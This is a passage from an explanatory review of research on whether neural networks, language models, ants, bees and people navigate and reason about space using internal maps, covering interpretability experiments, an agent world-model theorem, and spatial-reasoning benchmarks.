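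The two shortest-path models had no comparable turning point. They depended on the direction words throughout the network, and their accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers removed those words at later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these models keep computing positions from the moves and never form a complete layout. The full-tour model also had nearly identical activations for places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. Retraining on random walks made the activations look more like a grid, but the model still depended on the direction words.

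### Scores on a larger grid

Baumgartner and colleagues also tested the models on 5 × 5 grids, which none of them had met in training:

| Model | Task on the 5 × 5 grid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | Give one legal move and the place it leads to | 98.3% |
| Retrained | Write a whole shortest path (average over all distances) | 42.2% |
| Retrained | Write a whole shortest path from one edge to the opposite edge | 78% |
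| Full-tour | Write a whole shortest path from one edge to the opposite edge | 3.6% |

The random-walk model had a much easier task, which may be why it seems to generalise far better. A shortest path has to be right at every step, so a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete only 41% of four-step paths. The random-walk model had to get only one step right, and that step didn't have to lead anywhere in particular.

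A model could score 100% on the random-walk task by always going back the way it came, since that move is always legal and the name of the place it leads to has just appeared in the walk. After only two or three steps, the random-walk model was strongly biased toward going back, and its accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 71% at about 11 steps as this bias weakened, then rose above 96% beyond 30 steps, by which point the bias had almost disappeared. So the model wasn't just retracing its steps on long walks. It could also always name the starting place at the end of a round tour of the whole grid, which is better evidence that it had learned the layout, because retracing wouldn't give the right answer.

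The random-walk model also learned from its errors at every step of a 120-step walk. The shortest-path models were given a walk too, but they learned only from errors in their answers, which averaged four places in length. The random-walk model might therefore have formed coordinates because it had much more feedback about layout, and not because it was exploring rather than pursuing goals. Training a shortest-path model to predict the walk as well would help separate these explanations. The retrained model is also a poor test of what random walks can do from scratch, since it may have kept the method it learned from full tours.

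The blind navigator developed a map even though it was rewarded only for reaching a goal, which is another reason to doubt that training on goals prevents maps. It has to compress all its experience into a fixed-size memory, whereas GPT-2 can access any direction word in the text and so may have less need to build a layout. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the random-walk model could also access those words and still formed coordinates.

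### What an agent's choices reveal

Experiments like these can't show that every competent agent must know the layout of its world. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to prove something close to this in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and the probability of each outcome doesn't change over time. It assumes that the agent has at least two actions, observes the full state of the world, and doesn't choose at random.

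A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach B, then reach C", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to some depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the fraction by which the agent may fall short. Nothing else about its design or training matters.

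The researchers recover the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and someone wants to discover this from the agent's choices alone. They give the agent a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having the door open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If k is 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times, so the agent should press blue. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it should press red. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 70%. Even an agent with a δ of one third would have to make the same choices, because the worse option is always less than two thirds as likely as the better one.

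For a true probability p, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With goals of depth 101 and a δ of 0.1, the error for the door would be at most 0.07. Making this bound ten times smaller would take goals about a hundred times as deep. The researchers also tried a version of the method on a trained agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

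The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with its next state may reveal nothing about these probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover the blind navigator, both because it can't observe the walls and because its only kind of goal, reaching a single point, has a depth of 1. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes removed the need for full observation and extended the result to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices in a fully observed world, his proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that divides its choices between two options reveals less about which is more likely.

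In a building, the recovered probabilities would give the place each move leads to. They contain the same information as a graph with moves as labels, and someone could often work out coordinates from them. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent stores a graph or coordinates. Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning the model, but in Larkin and Simon's terms the two needn't be computationally equivalent. In the world with 20 states, recovering the model takes a series of questions for each of 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem, though no entry would stand for a place or predict an outcome.

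### Success without a settled layout

The shortest-path models are good counterexamples to the claim that spatial reasoning strictly requires a map, if a map means a layout that no longer depends on the moves used to build it. On 4 × 4 grids, the full-tour model always found a shortest path when given the kind of tour it was trained on, and the retrained model did so more than 97% of the time. The retrained model also generalised to some extent, scoring 78% on edge-to-edge paths that require four moves in the same direction, which a 4 × 4 grid doesn't allow. These models still used spatial information, but they apparently recalculated it from the walk.

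The tendency to form maps seems to depend heavily on how much the training task requires tracking position. The clearest coordinates appeared in a model that had to predict every step of long walks, while a linear decoder could not recover position from the internal representations of agents rewarded only for staying fed, watered, rested and healthy. This makes a general tendency doubtful, though three or four small systems are limited evidence.

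It is harder to say whether maps cause better generalisation, because Baumgartner's models differed in their tasks as well as in what they stored. The foraging agents provide a cleaner comparison, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues changed only whether the agents also had to report their position. In new arenas, the agents with this extra task did better when the arena was large, which supports the practical claim that some ways of handling space fail as the problem grows. However, the decoder recovered the agent's own position over time, which an agent can know without having a map of everything else.

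## Spatial and relational inference without a global map

The models that Baumgartner and colleagues trained found shortest paths without a settled layout, but they were small and had learned only one kind of task. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of general-purpose language models and found that these models mostly store relationships one pair at a time and combine them only when a question requires it.

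They tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and change their activations. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, then asked about another relationship that followed from them. For example, if Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, is Carol's grandmother Alice?

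The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings (such as age, height and rank at work), interactions (such as genes that activate or repress each other) and equivalence. None involved navigation. Three of the orderings were spatial ("east of", "north of" and "ahead of"), but each had only one dimension and no distances or routes.

In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names. The models had to answer in one word, without writing out reasoning first.

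### Splicing two prompts

Anything a model later uses about Alice, Beth and Carol must come from its activations while it reads the two statements. Qin and colleagues recorded these activations for two prompts, replaced part of one recording with part of the other to make what they call a "mosaic", and held the mosaic fixed while the model read a question. They ran each experiment 50 times with new names. The method is a form of activation patching and builds on similar swaps that Feng and Steinhardt used to study how language models attach properties to things.

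Their first experiment tested how a model connects a name to a relationship. For example, one prompt might be about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the other about Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same roles. The researchers replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those at the first mention of Eve, to see who the model would then identify as Eve's mother.

If the model attaches the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve, that fact should move with her activations, and the model should answer Daisy. If it instead stores a structure of roles and attaches names to them, Eve should take Beth's role, which makes Alice her mother. Gemma-3-27B, the model Qin and colleagues describe in most detail, answered Alice and gave almost no extra probability to Daisy.

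The model also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the second statement still named Beth as Carol's mother. Two separate mother-daughter pairs connected only by the name "Beth" can't explain this, so the model must have represented the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second as the same person. When asked who Alice's daughter was, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as if both names were attached to one role. Word order doesn't explain the results either, because swapping the position information for the first two names hardly changed the answers.

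A name and a role seem to combine in the simplest possible way, by addition:

activations for a name in a role ≈ (part for the name) + (part for the role)

If this is right, the difference between two roles should be the same whoever fills them. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's activations for Daisy in two prompts, one where she was the grandmother and one where she was the granddaughter. Subtracting the first set of activations from the second cancels the part for Daisy's name and leaves the change of role. They added this difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as though Alice and Carol had swapped roles in the family.

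Addition worked in most of the settings. The exceptions were all orderings, and Qin and colleagues give the three settings about places as examples. They suspect that the model copies some information about a name to the tokens just after it. The edit doesn't change those copies, so they may conflict with the edited activations. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for addition is still weakest in the settings closest to spatial reasoning.

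### Links or locations

None of this shows whether the roles form a graph or have positions in a coordinate system, because either could be independent of names. The two differ in when the model combines the relationships. With a graph, it stores a link from Alice to Beth and another from Beth to Carol, then follows both when asked about Alice and Carol. With coordinates, it works out a location for each person as it reads, much as in path integration, and later compares the locations.

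Generations can serve as a crude coordinate, with Alice at 0, her daughters at −1 and her mother at +1. The experiment used two prompts that differed only in the first relationship:

| Prompt | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 0 | −1 | −2 | granddaughter |
| Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 0 | +1 | 0 | sister |

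The second statement has the same words in both prompts, so a system that stores only links should store the same link for it each time. A system that stores locations should put Carol at −2 after the first prompt and at 0 after the second.

Qin and colleagues took the activations from "has daughter" to "Carol" in the second prompt's second statement and put them into the first prompt's recording. If those activations contain only a link, they repeat that Carol is Beth's daughter, and the model should combine this with the original link from Alice to Beth and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If they contain Carol's location, they place her in Alice's generation, and the model should answer that she is Alice's sister.

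The models generally treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, as the graph hypothesis predicts. Qin and colleagues report similar results across models and settings, and conclude that the models rely primarily on a graph of the stated relationships.

The qualifier "primarily" is needed because some of the family-tree results went the other way. When the researchers exchanged the two prompts, the model read "Alice has mother Beth" but received activations recorded after "Alice has daughter Beth". In this case, links predict that Carol is Alice's sister, while locations predict that she is Alice's granddaughter. Gemma-3-27B's answers matched the location prediction on two of the four reported questions and the link prediction on a third, even though the activations were exactly the same.

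The fourth question concerned only Beth and Carol. Both prompts state that Beth is Carol's mother, yet the splice disrupted the model's answer. Locations would explain this, because Beth is at +1 in the receiving prompt and Carol arrives at −2, three generations away, so they can't be mother and daughter. The researchers also considered whether the transferred activations might include a copy of the link between Alice and Beth, but this wouldn't easily explain the disrupted answer about Beth and Carol.

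Llama-3.1-70B also deviated from the graph prediction, even with the original arrangement. In plots of the model's activations, those at the second relationship word depended on both relationships, while those at Carol's name depended mostly on the latest one. The two kinds of information therefore seem to coexist, but Qin and colleagues don't know why a model uses one or the other for a given question.

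The experiment is less informative about places than about families. If the first prompt puts a library east of a museum and the museum east of a station, changing the first "east" to "west" leaves the order of the library and the station undetermined, because both are then west of the museum at unknown distances.

An account based on locations then predicts no definite answer, and the models don't reliably answer "Unknown" when the facts leave a question open. If a model would have guessed that the station was west of the library anyway, the accounts based on links and locations predict the same answer.

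Exact age differences provide a better test, because ages are positions on a line. If Alice is one year older than Beth, and Beth is one year older than Carol, then Alice is two years older than Carol. If Alice is instead one year younger than Beth, she and Carol are the same age. Both hypotheses now predict definite answers. Qin and colleagues don't list this setting among their notable exceptions to the graph result, so the models apparently didn't depend on a single number per person, even where one would have been enough.

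Still, every prompt contained only two links, too few for coordinates to save much work. A model that must answer at once can follow links only within its fixed number of layers, so it probably couldn't handle long chains this way. Written reasoning could also change the result, because once a model has written that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, it can use that relationship like any other statement. Qin and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate building a map from reasoning over it in models that reason in writing.

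### Planting a one-way false memory

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a system with roles and links has to find Beth's role, follow a link to her mother's role, and find the name attached to that role. It therefore needs to be able to look up roles by name and names by role.

A language model retrieves information from earlier tokens through keys and values, two lists of numbers that it computes from each token's activations. The keys determine which tokens the model retrieves from, and the values are what it retrieves. The model needs information about the name in the keys to find a role from a name, and in the values to find a name from a role. The first lookup also has to happen earlier than the second.

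Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging keys or values over many prompts with different names, which removes information about any particular name. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later layers, but failed with the reverse arrangement. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers could remove names from about 99% of the keys and values before performance dropped significantly.

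They then replaced the values that led from Alice's role to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth but now answered that Beth's mother was Daisy, so its two answers did not fit any single family tree.

The edit changed a label and left the structure alone, so this result doesn't add evidence against coordinates. Moving a town in a coordinate table would change its relations in both directions at once, but a program with a perfect table could make the same mistake if it used separate indexes to find positions from names and names from positions, and someone corrupted the second. The experiment shows that one lookup can be changed without changing the other, and the evidence for links over locations still rests on the previous experiment. Even the identified keys and values weren't indispensable, because at some stages of the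 removal the discarded ones could support correct answers by themselves.

### Symbols and systematicity

A classical symbol-processing program would also find a role, follow links and find a name. Qin and colleagues make this comparison, describing the models as approximating a machine that works on structured symbols by rules that depend on how the symbols are arranged. The models learned by predicting text, without anyone building in those symbols or rules.

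The comparison goes back to a 1988 argument by Pylyshyn and Jerry Fodor. They used "systematicity" to mean that certain mental abilities occur together. Someone who can think that town B is east of town A can also think that A is east of B, whether or not it is true. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that thoughts are built from reusable parts, so anyone with the parts and the rule for combining them can form both thoughts. They argued that neural networks gave no reason to expect the two abilities to occur together, unless a network simply implemented a symbol system.

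Qin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the ability to extend an inference immediately to new things in the same arrangement. Their results with random names show this ability well. The role-swap experiment comes closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example because it reverses the roles of the same names.

The results favour the view that a network can learn to implement something like a symbol system, a possibility Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed. But they don't fully answer the original challenge, because smaller models with much the same design often couldn't do the tasks, so the design alone doesn't guarantee the ability. Qin and colleagues also call their description approximate, and suspect that departures from it explain much of thinking systems' flexibility. They cite related proposals about symbol-like processing in models that take images as well as text, including one by Assouel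 and colleagues (2025) and one by Cui and colleagues (2026) about how such models bind things to spatial positions.

Despite all this, they call what they found a cognitive map, meaning an internal structure that supports inferences beyond direct experience. This is close to Tolman's loose usage and doesn't require geometry. The structure they describe is mostly a cognitive graph whose nodes are symbols. Their main result is evidence that language models don't arrange things in an internal space, although the title could be read to mean that they do.

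### New shortcuts without a central map

Many psychologists have treated an animal's ability to take a new shortcut as the sign of a cognitive map. *Navigating space and the developing mind* (2025) objects that Tolman's experiments didn't, strictly speaking, prove that his rats had one. Evidence from insects strengthens this objection.

Desert ants can wander more than a hundred metres from their nest and head straight back by path integration. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) tested how much of ant and bee navigation a simulated network could reproduce without joining its memories into one map. The network's path integrator tracks the animal's position relative to the nest as a "current vector". The network also stores a vector for each food site and a compass direction to follow for each familiar landmark. Other units determine whether the animal is heading out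 or home, and which food site it is looking for. Only memories that fit the current aim can affect steering, and a recognised landmark overrides path integration. The memories can't access each other's contents, and the network doesn't store the order of the landmarks.

It can still take new shortcuts. Shrink the layout of the three towns to metres, with the nest at A and food at B and C. The simulated ant has visited each food site from the nest but has never walked between them. One day it walks to B, finds nothing there, and switches to looking for C. It steers by

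direction to walk = stored vector for the goal − current vector

Its current vector is (3, 0) because it has just walked to B. Subtracting this from C's stored vector of (3, 4) gives (0, 4), so it walks 4 metres north to C. It never compares its memory of B with its memory of C, because it already has B's position from walking there.

Cruse and Wehner also describe a test that the network should fail. An experimenter catches the ant as it leaves the nest and carries it to B, so the path integrator records no movement:

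| How the ant got to B | Current vector | Direction Cruse and Wehner's network takes | Direction from comparing stored positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked from the nest | (3, 0) | (0, 4), which leads to C | (0, 4), which leads to C |
| Carried from the nest | (0, 0) | (3, 4), which ends 3 metres east of C | (0, 4), which leads to C |

An animal that recognised B and could compare its stored positions would still find C.

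The network contains the coordinates of B and C, both measured from the nest, but it has no process that can subtract one from the other. Cruse and Wehner therefore do not count it as a cognitive map, a term they reserve for systems that can use a memory outside the context in which it was acquired.

Real ants can take the first kind of shortcut. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, whose walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. The channels were at 45 degrees to each other, and the feeders were 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the entrances and about 4.1 metres apart. In the test, each ant walked to the first feeder's location, found the feeder gone, and entered a new channel that led towards the second feeder in one direction and away from it in the other.

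Of 60 trained ants, 40 first turned round on the side where the second feeder had been. By chance, at least that many would do so in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. Among ants that knew only the first feeder, eight turned round on the left and nine on the right. The trained ants therefore used their knowledge of the second feeder. But they had all walked to the first feeder themselves, so the result fits both Cruse and Wehner's network and an animal that can compare stored positions.

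### The dispute over bees

Honeybees come closer to the displacement test. In a 2005 study, Randolf Menzel and colleagues trained bees to fly to a feeder, caught them as they left it, and released them somewhere else. Radar showed that the bees first flew the direction and distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched in loops, after which most flew straight to the hive, while others flew to the feeder first and then home. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019) adds that neither the hive nor the feeder was visible from where these straight flights began.

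Menzel's group concluded that the bees had located themselves on a map. Cruse and Wehner reproduced the flights home with a simulated bee that searched until it found a familiar landmark, then followed the direction stored with that landmark. A bee can do this without seeing the hive, so the explanation remains possible when the hive is out of sight.

Their explanation for the bees that visited the feeder first is weaker. It requires the urges to go out and to go home to alternate after the bee is released, and Cruse and Wehner admit that they don't know why the outward urge would be active. A map explains these flights more easily, since a bee that knows where it is can choose either destination. *Navigation outside of the box* (2014) describes further radar evidence of bees taking shortcuts between the hive and several feeders, and changing their choices with the distances and angles involved.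 This flexibility supports a map, but a bee's past flights over open country are hard to reconstruct, and any of these places might have had familiar landmarks nearby.

In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by studying bumblebees that walked across a plain, symmetrical arena 1.5 metres wide. Polarised light from above served as a compass. After three days of training, the researchers turned the light by 90 degrees, so the remembered direction of the hive no longer matched the real one. The bees gradually switched from the old direction to the new one.

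In the key test, the researchers carried 13 bees from the hive to the feeder, so the bees had no outward journey from which to compute the way home by path integration. The bees still set off mostly along the line to the hive, although they also searched the old location to a lesser extent. They must have recalled a stored direction, and their searches of the old location suggest that they had also kept the earlier memory.

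Patel and colleagues propose that bees could combine such memories into a "vector map". In the triangle above, the vector home from B is (−3, 0) and the vector home from C is (−3, −4). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4), the vector from B to C. This would work even if the animal had been carried to B, provided it recognised the place. But the experiment showed only that the bees could store and recall vectors. Both memories led home from the same feeder, and the bees didn't have to combine vectors from two places.

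If bees do make that calculation, the dispute is partly about terminology. Patel and colleagues call the vector map decentralised because each vector is attached to a separate familiar place. Yet giving every place a vector to the same hive gives it a position in a shared frame, and a system that can subtract any two of those vectors has a coordinate code. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, describes the bee's memory as a network of places with geographically defined positions, which isn't very different. The remaining disagreement is whether a bee can use what it knows about one place to work out the way to another without having just travelled between them or finding a landmark that gives the direction.

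### From landmark to landmark

People may often navigate without even the vectors that ants use. Rolls proposes in *Neurons including hippocampal spatial view cells, and navigation in primates including humans* (2021) that people usually travel by approaching one landmark after another. Someone might walk to a church, then to a bookshop, then to a college, looking for each in turn. They need to recognise each landmark and remember which comes next, but they don't need to know where the landmarks lie relative to one another, or even where the journey starts, as long as the first landmark is in view.

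The theory builds on spatial view cells, which researchers have found in and around the hippocampus of monkeys. Each cell fires when the monkey looks at a particular location, largely regardless of where the monkey is standing or which way its head is turned. Place cells in rats, by contrast, indicate where the animal itself is. In a 2020 study that Rolls cites, 22% of the hippocampal neurons recorded in macaques responded to the location the animal was facing, and only 5% to the animal's own location.

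If something blocks the view of the landmark, Rolls suggests that the brain can briefly use the person's own movements to update where it should be. For landmarks that nobody can approach, he proposes that the traveller instead change direction when the landmark reaches a certain compass bearing. For example, the traveller might turn left when a distant tower is due north. He illustrates these methods with computer simulations and contrasts them with triangulation, which does need a map.

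Landmark following allows shortcuts only to landmarks that are in view. Someone at the church who can see the college can skip the bookshop and walk straight there, even if they have never taken that route. If buildings hide the college, the remembered sequence of landmarks doesn't give its direction. Cruse and Wehner's ant could still take the shortcut, provided it had walked to the church and had a stored vector for the college.

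Spatial view cells show that the primate brain has the kind of information Rolls's method needs, but not that people usually navigate this way. The same cells could help someone with a map recognise where they are on it.

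## Whether pictures and explicit maps improve performance

A system that can reason about space without a map might still do better with one. Researchers have asked models to draw pictures or write out maps, given them correct maps, and built spatial structure into networks before training them. These experiments test the practical claim that other formats are too inefficient. The results are often hard to interpret because a correct map usually supplies new facts as well as a new format.

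### Assembling letters into objects

Imagine a capital D. Rotate it 90 degrees to the left, then attach a capital J to the bottom centre. What does the result look like?

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah asked people to combine shapes in their minds and name the object that resulted. In one puzzle, people imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left and put a capital J beneath it, which makes an umbrella. Nobody should be able to guess the object before the last step, so many psychologists took success as evidence that people build a picture in their minds and then recognise something new in it.

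In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave such puzzles to language models. They adapted 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, which could not have been in the models' training data. For comparison, 100 people each listened to recorded instructions for 15 of the 60 items and answered without drawing anything. Several answers can fit the same shape, so 376 other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the intended result, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The researchers averaged these ratings with their own.

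| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (trained on text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (trained on text) | 1.58 |

The top three are reasoning models, which produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The evidence that o3 beat people is weaker than for the other two. Because McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons, they set a stricter threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.0028. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro met it, but o3's p-value was 0.0067.

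### Whether the models used pictures

McCarty and Morales think the models probably solved the puzzles by manipulating language, which would mean that the task doesn't require a picture-like format. Coordinates show that it doesn't. Suppose the straight stroke of the D runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2), and its curve bulges out to (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The stroke then runs from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the top of the curve is at (−1, 1), above the middle of the stroke. This makes a dome with a flat base, and a J hanging from (−1, 0) gives it a hooked handle. A model that works this out in writing then only has to identify the object with that shape.

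It is harder to establish whether the models did anything like this. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.97, 2.53 and 2.04 as the researchers reduced its reasoning effort. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 relies on language to solve the task. The decline does suggest that GPT-5 can't form a finished picture as soon as it has read the instructions. But longer reasoning also gives a network more computation of every kind, and we can't tell from the scores what its activations represent along the way.

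A high score from a model trained only on text would be the best evidence for purely language-like imagery, but McCarty and Morales found no such model. The three top scorers all accept images as input and learned from images as well as text. Every open-weight model scored below people, and the difference between the two Qwen models could be due to chance (p = 0.109). The successful models may therefore depend on what they learned from pictures, whatever format they store it in.

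The researchers also had o3 generate an image at each step, using a separate tool, GPT-image-1, and consult the images when answering. Its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes according to instructions, so o3 may have been consulting the wrong pictures. Image generation made no significant difference to two weaker models, and the researchers didn't try it with GPT-5.

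A high score doesn't show that a model experiences mental images, although the paper's subtitle refers to "emergent mental imagery". Even among the human participants, those who reported more vivid imagery did no better, and the one person with aphantasia had the fifth-highest score.

### Pictures as reasoning steps

*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) introduces 546 problems that should require intermediate images, such as sketches or drawings of a path. Models did better when given correct images made for each problem. Text prompts designed to match the images helped much less, as did extra attempts. This suggests that pictures help more than text, at least for problems chosen because they seem to need pictures. But a prompt that tells a model how to proceed may leave out facts that the picture contains, such as where two lines cross, so the pictures' advantage may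 come partly from extra information rather than their format.

Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, found that pictures can be useful in training even if a model never draws one afterwards. They trained a teacher model on worked solutions that alternated between text and correct images. They then trained a student model to match the teacher's predictions for each next word while seeing only the original problem image and the text. They tested both models, without intermediate images, on graph problems, pattern puzzles, Tetris-like puzzles and visual search. The student averaged 75.5%, the teacher 61.2%, and the model both started from 57.6%.

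These figures don't show that text beats pictures. The teacher had learned to rely on images that were missing from the test, and it did worse than the original model on the graph and Tetris problems. The student learned to work without images, but it learned this from a teacher that had seen them.

A separate measurement suggests that pictures can also hinder a model. Yang and colleagues tested how well a model predicted the next words of a correct solution, with and without images between the steps. The images made its predictions worse, and the effect grew as the solution went on. Irrelevant images, such as a plain grey background, made the predictions worse still. A plain grey image contains no misleading information about the answer, so the interruption itself seems to cause some of the harm. o3's images could also do harm by interrupting, in addition to any mistakes in them.

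Other systems try to reduce these problems by changing how a model produces images. *ThinkMorph* (2025) describes a single model that generates both text and images as it reasons, each supplying what the other lacks. Instead of drawing, some models produce "latent" images, which are lists of numbers that stand in for pictures. Yang and colleagues tested two of these models, LVR-7B and MONET-7B, which averaged only about 33% on their four kinds of problem. LVR-7B scored 66.5% on visual search, slightly above the teacher, but 17.5% on graph problems. Latent images may help a model find something in a picture without helping it reason about connections, although the two models were also trained differently, which could explain much of the difference.

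*Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) likewise uses a model that feeds its hidden states back into itself, without written reasoning or drawing. It cautions that the case for studying different reasoning formats doesn't show that text is always inadequate or that continuous states like these are necessary.

### Exploring rooms and writing maps

Maps are easier to evaluate than pictures because a researcher can compare each position with the true one. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects. Each model had up to 20 steps, and at each step it could turn, look around or go to an object it could see. It then answered questions about directions, routes, views from other places and the overall layout.

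The researchers built each set of rooms in two versions. In the text version, looking around produced descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near", so the models didn't have to recognise anything. In the visual version, they received rendered images. The researchers also tested how well the models reasoned about observations that a simple scripted explorer had collected.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
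|---|---|---|
| Text, model explores | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Text, scripted explorer | 90.4% | 86.5% |
| Images, model explores | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Images, scripted explorer | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Correct map supplied | about 95% | about 95% |

Three people who tried a few of the scenes had the opposite pattern, scoring 96.4% with images and 86.7% with text.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence for maps than it first appears, because the supplied map was a written list of coordinates and facing directions, which gave the models correct facts that they might otherwise have missed or misread. The text condition with a scripted explorer helps separate the benefit of the map format from the benefit of those facts. The explorer chose viewpoints whose observations would determine how the objects were arranged, so the models already had the content they needed. In that condition the map raised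 their scores by only about 5 to 9 points, compared with about 35 to 38 points with images.

Most of the gain with images therefore seems to come from correct content. The smaller gain with text could still come from the format. The supplied map already combines the separate observations, as the coordinate table did for the three towns, so the models have less to work out.

The models did slightly worse when they had to write out their own map before answering than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the written map loses some of what the model represents internally. The scores also fit another explanation, that the models have no internal map better than the one they write and work out each answer from their observations, so writing a map gives them another chance to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also cite two earlier benchmarks, VSI-Bench and MindCube,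 in which producing a map or layout improved models' answers, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

The researchers asked for a map at every step to see when errors arose. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for the positions of objects it had just seen for the first time, but only 42.0% for positions in its final map. The models often replaced a correct position with a wrong one later. Even in the text version, the positions of previously seen objects were no worse than at the step before in only about two thirds of checks.

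The advantage in updating that Camp saw in maps depends on the other markers staying in place when someone moves one. They do on a paper map, but a language model has to rewrite every object's position with each update and can change any of them by mistake.

The models also failed to make some necessary updates. After the first exploration, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and let the models look again. When GPT-5.2 received images, it still gave the old facing direction for 68.9% of the turned objects, compared with 5.5% when it received text. Both versions required the same kind of written map, so the map's format can't explain this difference. The models also had trouble recognising facing directions in images before anything had moved.

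### The same maze as a list and as a grid

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared two written forms of the same mazes. One was a list of connected cells, with entries such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)". The other was a grid of characters, with a symbol for each wall and open cell. The models had to give the shortest path as a series of coordinates. These are the results for 50 mazes of each size when the prompt told the models to reason step by step:

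| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the four models did much worse with the format that looks like a map. A person looking at the grid on paper can see at a glance which way is open, but a language model receives it as a single string of characters, so a cell and the one directly below it are a full row of characters apart. The list states every connection explicitly and uses the same coordinates that the answer requires. As with Larkin and Simon's diagrams, the layout helps only a reader who knows how to use it.

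The prompt mattered too. Given the list, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes when it reasoned first and none when it had to answer without reasoning. But Gemini scored between 30% and 34% on the 5 × 5 grids whatever the prompt, so something about the grid version other than the difficulty of reasoning may have held the scores down. In the example that Li and colleagues print, walls take up whole cells, while in the list a wall is a missing connection between two cells. Converting the list into a grid may require extra cells for the walls, and positions in the grid would then no longer match the coordinates in the list. The scoring was also strict, because a path counted as correct only if it matched the reference solution exactly, even though the mazes contained loops.

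Li and colleagues conclude that language models don't develop robust spatial world models, because a model that understood the maze should solve it whether it is presented as a list or a grid. They acknowledge that their evidence is only behavioural, but their conclusion still goes further than the results. A model might build a good internal map from the list but fail to build one from the grid, just as a person might understand a route described in English but not in Finnish.

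They also repeated a question about distances later in the same prompt, and Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the answer again in full. This isn't evidence against a map either, because a program with a perfect plan of the maze would also have to search for the shortest path again unless it had saved the answer.

### Adding up movements

These experiments all used existing models and changed either the input or what the model had to write. Other researchers have built spatial structure into the network itself. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) changes how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps track of position.

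A transformer looks up earlier tokens by comparing them with the current one. Many transformers use a method called rotary encoding to tell where tokens are. It rotates part of each token's activations by an angle that grows steadily along the text, so the comparison depends on how many tokens apart two words are. In a MapFormer, the angle instead depends on the movements described so far:

angle at step t = ω × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)

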